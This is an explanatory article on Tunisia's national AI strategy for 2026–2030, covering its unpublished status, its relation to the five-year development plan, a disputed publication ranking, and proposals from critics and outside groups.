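The government has made public only the general principles of its national AI strategy for 2026–2030, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that anyone had approved it. The communication technologies minister, Sofiene Hemissi, described the strategy's main axes to a meeting of ministers in Tunis on 15 August 2026, but the government did not list them publicly or release the text.

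### The meeting of 15 August

Prime Minister Sarah Zafrani chaired the meeting, a restricted ministerial council, in which the head of government and selected ministers deal with one subject. The subject was progress on digital projects in general. The government's account mostly covers online services that ministries had finished in the first half of the year, such as a school portal, a platform for investors and passport renewal for Tunisians abroad. Another 114 projects were under way. AI does not appear in the description of any named project.

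Hemissi's presentation of the strategy gets a single sentence near the end. According to the government, the axes confirm Tunisia's commitment to using the technological revolution while respecting people, protecting their privacy and constitutional rights, strengthening national sovereignty and defending cyberspace against growing risks. These are principles almost any government could endorse, whereas axes are normally fields of action, such as the skills, research and teaching tools in the universities' 2025 proposal.

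The government says Tunisia's position between Europe, Africa and the Arab world already makes it a regional centre for exporting digital services. The state-owned newspaper La Presse, in an article republished as allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), interprets this as an ambition to help Tunisian companies sell abroad. That is a reasonable reading, but the government gave no export target and no measure to support exporters.

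| What a strategy needs | What the government made public in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aims | General ones: economic and social change, rights, sovereignty, cybersecurity |
| Measures | None |
| Targets | None |
| Budget | None |
| Responsible body | None named, though Hemissi presented the strategy |
| Timetable | The years 2026–2030, with no dates in between |
| Full text | Not released |

Hemissi's document may contain much more, since a short official summary of a long meeting leaves most things out. Zafrani said at the same meeting that the government follows up its digital projects by precisely measuring their performance and real effects, but nobody outside the government can yet measure the AI strategy this way.

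Two of the principles would mean very different things depending on the missing details. Tunisia has had a personal data law since 2004, so a promise to protect privacy could mean enforcing that law, amending it or writing new rules for AI. The government said it was working on the legal framework for the digital economy, but did not connect this to AI.

"Sovereignty" is even vaguer. It could mean keeping public data on servers in Tunisia, which the government already supports by certifying Tunisian cloud providers. It could also mean training Tunisian models, which would cost far more, or being able to change foreign suppliers.

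### Presented, with no record of approval

A restricted council can agree on a policy, set priorities and instruct ministries. Bills and decrees go to the full Council of Ministers, as the decree for the AI engineering institute did in 2024. A strategy does not have to be a law or a decree, so the ministers could have approved the AI strategy on 15 August. A ministerial meeting approved the wider digital strategy in this way in June 2022.

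The official account records Hemissi's presentation of the axes but no decision on them. The ministers probably did not approve the strategy that day, because the government would have had every reason to announce the approval of its first national AI strategy, eight years after promising one.

No approval, decree or published text has appeared since. In early November, the news site Mansheet reported Hemissi as saying that the 2027 budget would speed up digital transformation and expand the use of AI. *Budget 2027* (Dejoui, 2026) mentions more familiar projects: the ministry was still digitising the investment portal, the school information system and the business register. It is unclear how much of the budget, if any, will pay for the AI strategy.

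On 5 December Sami Ayari, co-founder of the Tunisian AI Society, was still calling for a national strategy with objectives, resources and clear governance, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*. This suggests that Hemissi's August presentation had not given people in the field what they were asking for. It does not prove that the strategy remains unfinished, because Ayari may have been either criticising what Hemissi presented or speaking generally.

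### How the strategy relates to the development plan

The AI strategy covers the same years as Tunisia's five-year economic and social plan, which has a much firmer status. The bill to approve the plan went to the Council of Ministers in June 2026. The lower house, the Assembly of the Representatives of the People, passed it on 10 July by 64 votes to 24, with 15 abstentions. A week later the second chamber, the National Council of Regions and Districts, passed it by 56 to 6, with five abstentions, as allAfrica reported. The law was in the official gazette by 23 July, when L'Économiste Maghrébin's *Plan de développement 2026-2030* (2026) appeared.

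The plan also sets measurable targets, which the public version of the AI strategy lacks. By 2030 the government wants economic growth of about 4.2 per cent, a budget deficit close to 3 per cent, a poverty rate below 15 per cent and 35 per cent of energy from renewable sources. Some of these targets may be out of reach.

The plan's main axes, as La Presse listed them after the final vote, include modernising the economy, infrastructure, the security of energy, water and food supplies, and more effective public services, but not AI. AI appears in a narrower part of the plan, a national vision for digital transition that the government presented in July. African Manager's *La Tunisie mise sur l'IA, la souveraineté des données et l'investissement* (2026) calls this vision a digital strategy for 2026–2030 and puts AI first among its priorities, ahead of data sovereignty and investment.

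Two texts for the same period could therefore be called Tunisia's AI policy, the development plan and the separate AI strategy. Parliament approved only the development plan, including whatever it contains about AI. Hemissi presented the AI strategy four weeks after the second chamber's vote, and nothing in the government's account indicates that it is part of the law.

The connection could still help with funding, because the plan is the reference framework for public policy over the five years, according to allAfrica. A ministry asking for money for AI would have a stronger case if it could cite a commitment in the plan.

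The two texts also seem to have come about differently. *Plan de développement 2026-2030* (Dridi, 2026) describes the development plan as a turn towards bottom-up planning and as the first five-year plan conceived in the spirit of the new constitution. The government has not described any similar consultation for the AI strategy, although even the 2018 project began with an open workshop.

### Is Tunisia 29th in the world?

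In August, the government supported its case by saying that Tunisia ranked 29th in the world in "the index of scientific publications in AI". It did not identify the index, its publisher or the year, so readers cannot check the figure.

It is also unclear what the index counts. Such rankings can differ a great deal depending on whether they count papers or citations, which journals and conferences they include, how many years they cover and how they treat papers with authors in several countries. La Presse's headline said Tunisia was entering the world's top 30, which implies a recent rise, but the government gave no earlier position, so there is no evidence that the country has risen.

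The figure could be right, given how much Tunisian scientists publish, though 29th place would be a strong result for a country of about 12 million people. But research output was never the main weakness. Ezzine complained in 2020 that research had too little to do with the economy, and a high rank for publications is compatible with that complaint and may even illustrate it.

The Oxford Insights index measures governments' readiness for AI, so its ranking of Tunisia would not contradict the other ranking even if both came from the same year. A country can have good computer scientists and a government that makes little use of them. Readiness is the more relevant measure for a strategy that is supposed to change what the government does, but Tunisia's 77th place in 2021 is too old to describe the country in 2026.

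### The official case and its critics

Besides the ranking, the government relied on three advantages: engineers and academics with an international reputation, the country's location, and the Startup Act. Parliament passed it in April 2018, the month the first AI strategy project began. The act offers tax relief and other benefits to young companies that obtain an official start-up label. The government called it a pioneering law that provides an ideal environment for innovation.

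All three advantages existed before the strategy. They are good reasons to think Tunisia could do well in AI, but they do not show what the government will now do differently. Two days after the meeting, Bahoury (2026), in *Souveraineté numérique*, made the strategy's vagueness the headline of an article in L'Économiste Maghrébin. Judging by what the government has released, that description is fair.

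La Presse was more specific about the obstacles on 30 August. It agreed that Tunisia had skilled people, an active scientific community and start-ups, but found that the country still depended heavily on foreign technology and infrastructure and struggled to produce anything at scale. According to allAfrica, the difficulties included computing power, finance and fragmented data. The official case does not address any of these. Talented engineers cannot train a model on hospital records held in incompatible systems, and labelled start-ups still need money to buy graphics processors.

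Ayari proposes a partial solution. Like GIZ's Norman Schräpel in 2021, he prefers practical applications to competing with the United States or China, and he wants Tunisian engineers to adapt open-source models to the country's own data, languages and needs. This would require much less computing power than building models from scratch, but Tunisia would still depend on foreign technology, since the original models would mostly come from abroad. Ahmed points out that even advanced European economies depend on dominant suppliers in parts of the technology chain, so if the government takes sovereignty to mean complete independence, it is seeking something that much richer countries do not have.

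Ayari's other proposals fill in much of what is missing from the August account:

- AI would go first to agriculture, health, energy, finance, industry and public administration.
- The state would act as strategist, regulator and first customer for innovative companies, and make it easier for start-ups to win public contracts.
- A dedicated technology fund and clearer rules on moving capital would help Tunisians abroad to invest.
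- Universities would teach AI in every degree course, and workers in exposed sectors would get retraining.

Buying from start-ups is probably the most useful of these for a government with little money, because it redirects money that ministries would spend anyway. It would also test whether official confidence in the Startup Act is justified. Ayari wants a revised act that supports young companies more as they grow, which suggests that the present law falls short for companies past their first stage.

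The government has not indicated whether its plan for "exporting digital solutions and services" favours subcontracting or product development. Tunisian technology companies already do a lot of subcontracting for foreign clients, and Ayari wants them to move on to developing products and owning the intellectual property. Expanding subcontracting would mainly require more engineers, while creating products would also require investors willing to wait for a return and customers at home willing to try something new.

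### Two proposals from outside the government

A search for a published Tunisian AI strategy to 2030 may well turn up "TunisIA", which is a white paper by ATUGE, an association of Tunisian graduates of leading French schools, and not a government document. The association presented it alongside the Tunisia Global Forum, a conference in Tunis on 21 July 2026, less than four weeks before Hemissi's presentation. The paper proposes a national strategy to put Tunisia at the forefront of AI by 2030, according to allAfrica, and ATUGE released it openly so that others could discuss and add to it.

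Hemissi's strategy and ATUGE's white paper are easy to confuse because their dates and titles are similar. allAfrica reported that the white paper "sets" strategic directions to 2030, but ATUGE is an association that can propose directions, not commit a ministry or a budget. There is no evidence that Hemissi's strategy draws on the white paper, though officials could easily have read it.

ATUGE does have an audience that the government needs. Réalités' *Tunisia Global Forum 2026* (2026) reported more than 2,600 attendees from 38 countries and over 150 exhibiting companies and start-ups. Many of the engineers and investors Ayari hopes to attract from abroad belong to the same circles. People can also read and criticise the white paper, which they cannot do with the official strategy.

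The other proposal comes from the Tunisian Institute for Strategic Studies (ITES), a public research institute, which published the study "Artificial Intelligence, a Lever for the Social Role of the State" in December 2025. According to APP's *AI could offer Tunisia an opportunity to renew social pact*, the study concludes that AI could speed up social and economic development and help renew the social pact by serving the common good.

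ITES starts from what the state owes its citizens, while ATUGE starts from Tunisia's place in the world. The government's August account includes some of both, combining exports and competitiveness with social justice and smaller regional gaps. These aims can compete for the same money. A fund for exporting companies would probably favour Tunis and the coast, where most of them are, while better online health services would matter more in the poorer interior. Neither the ITES study nor the white paper is government policy, and the government has yet to show how it would choose between such uses under its own strategy.
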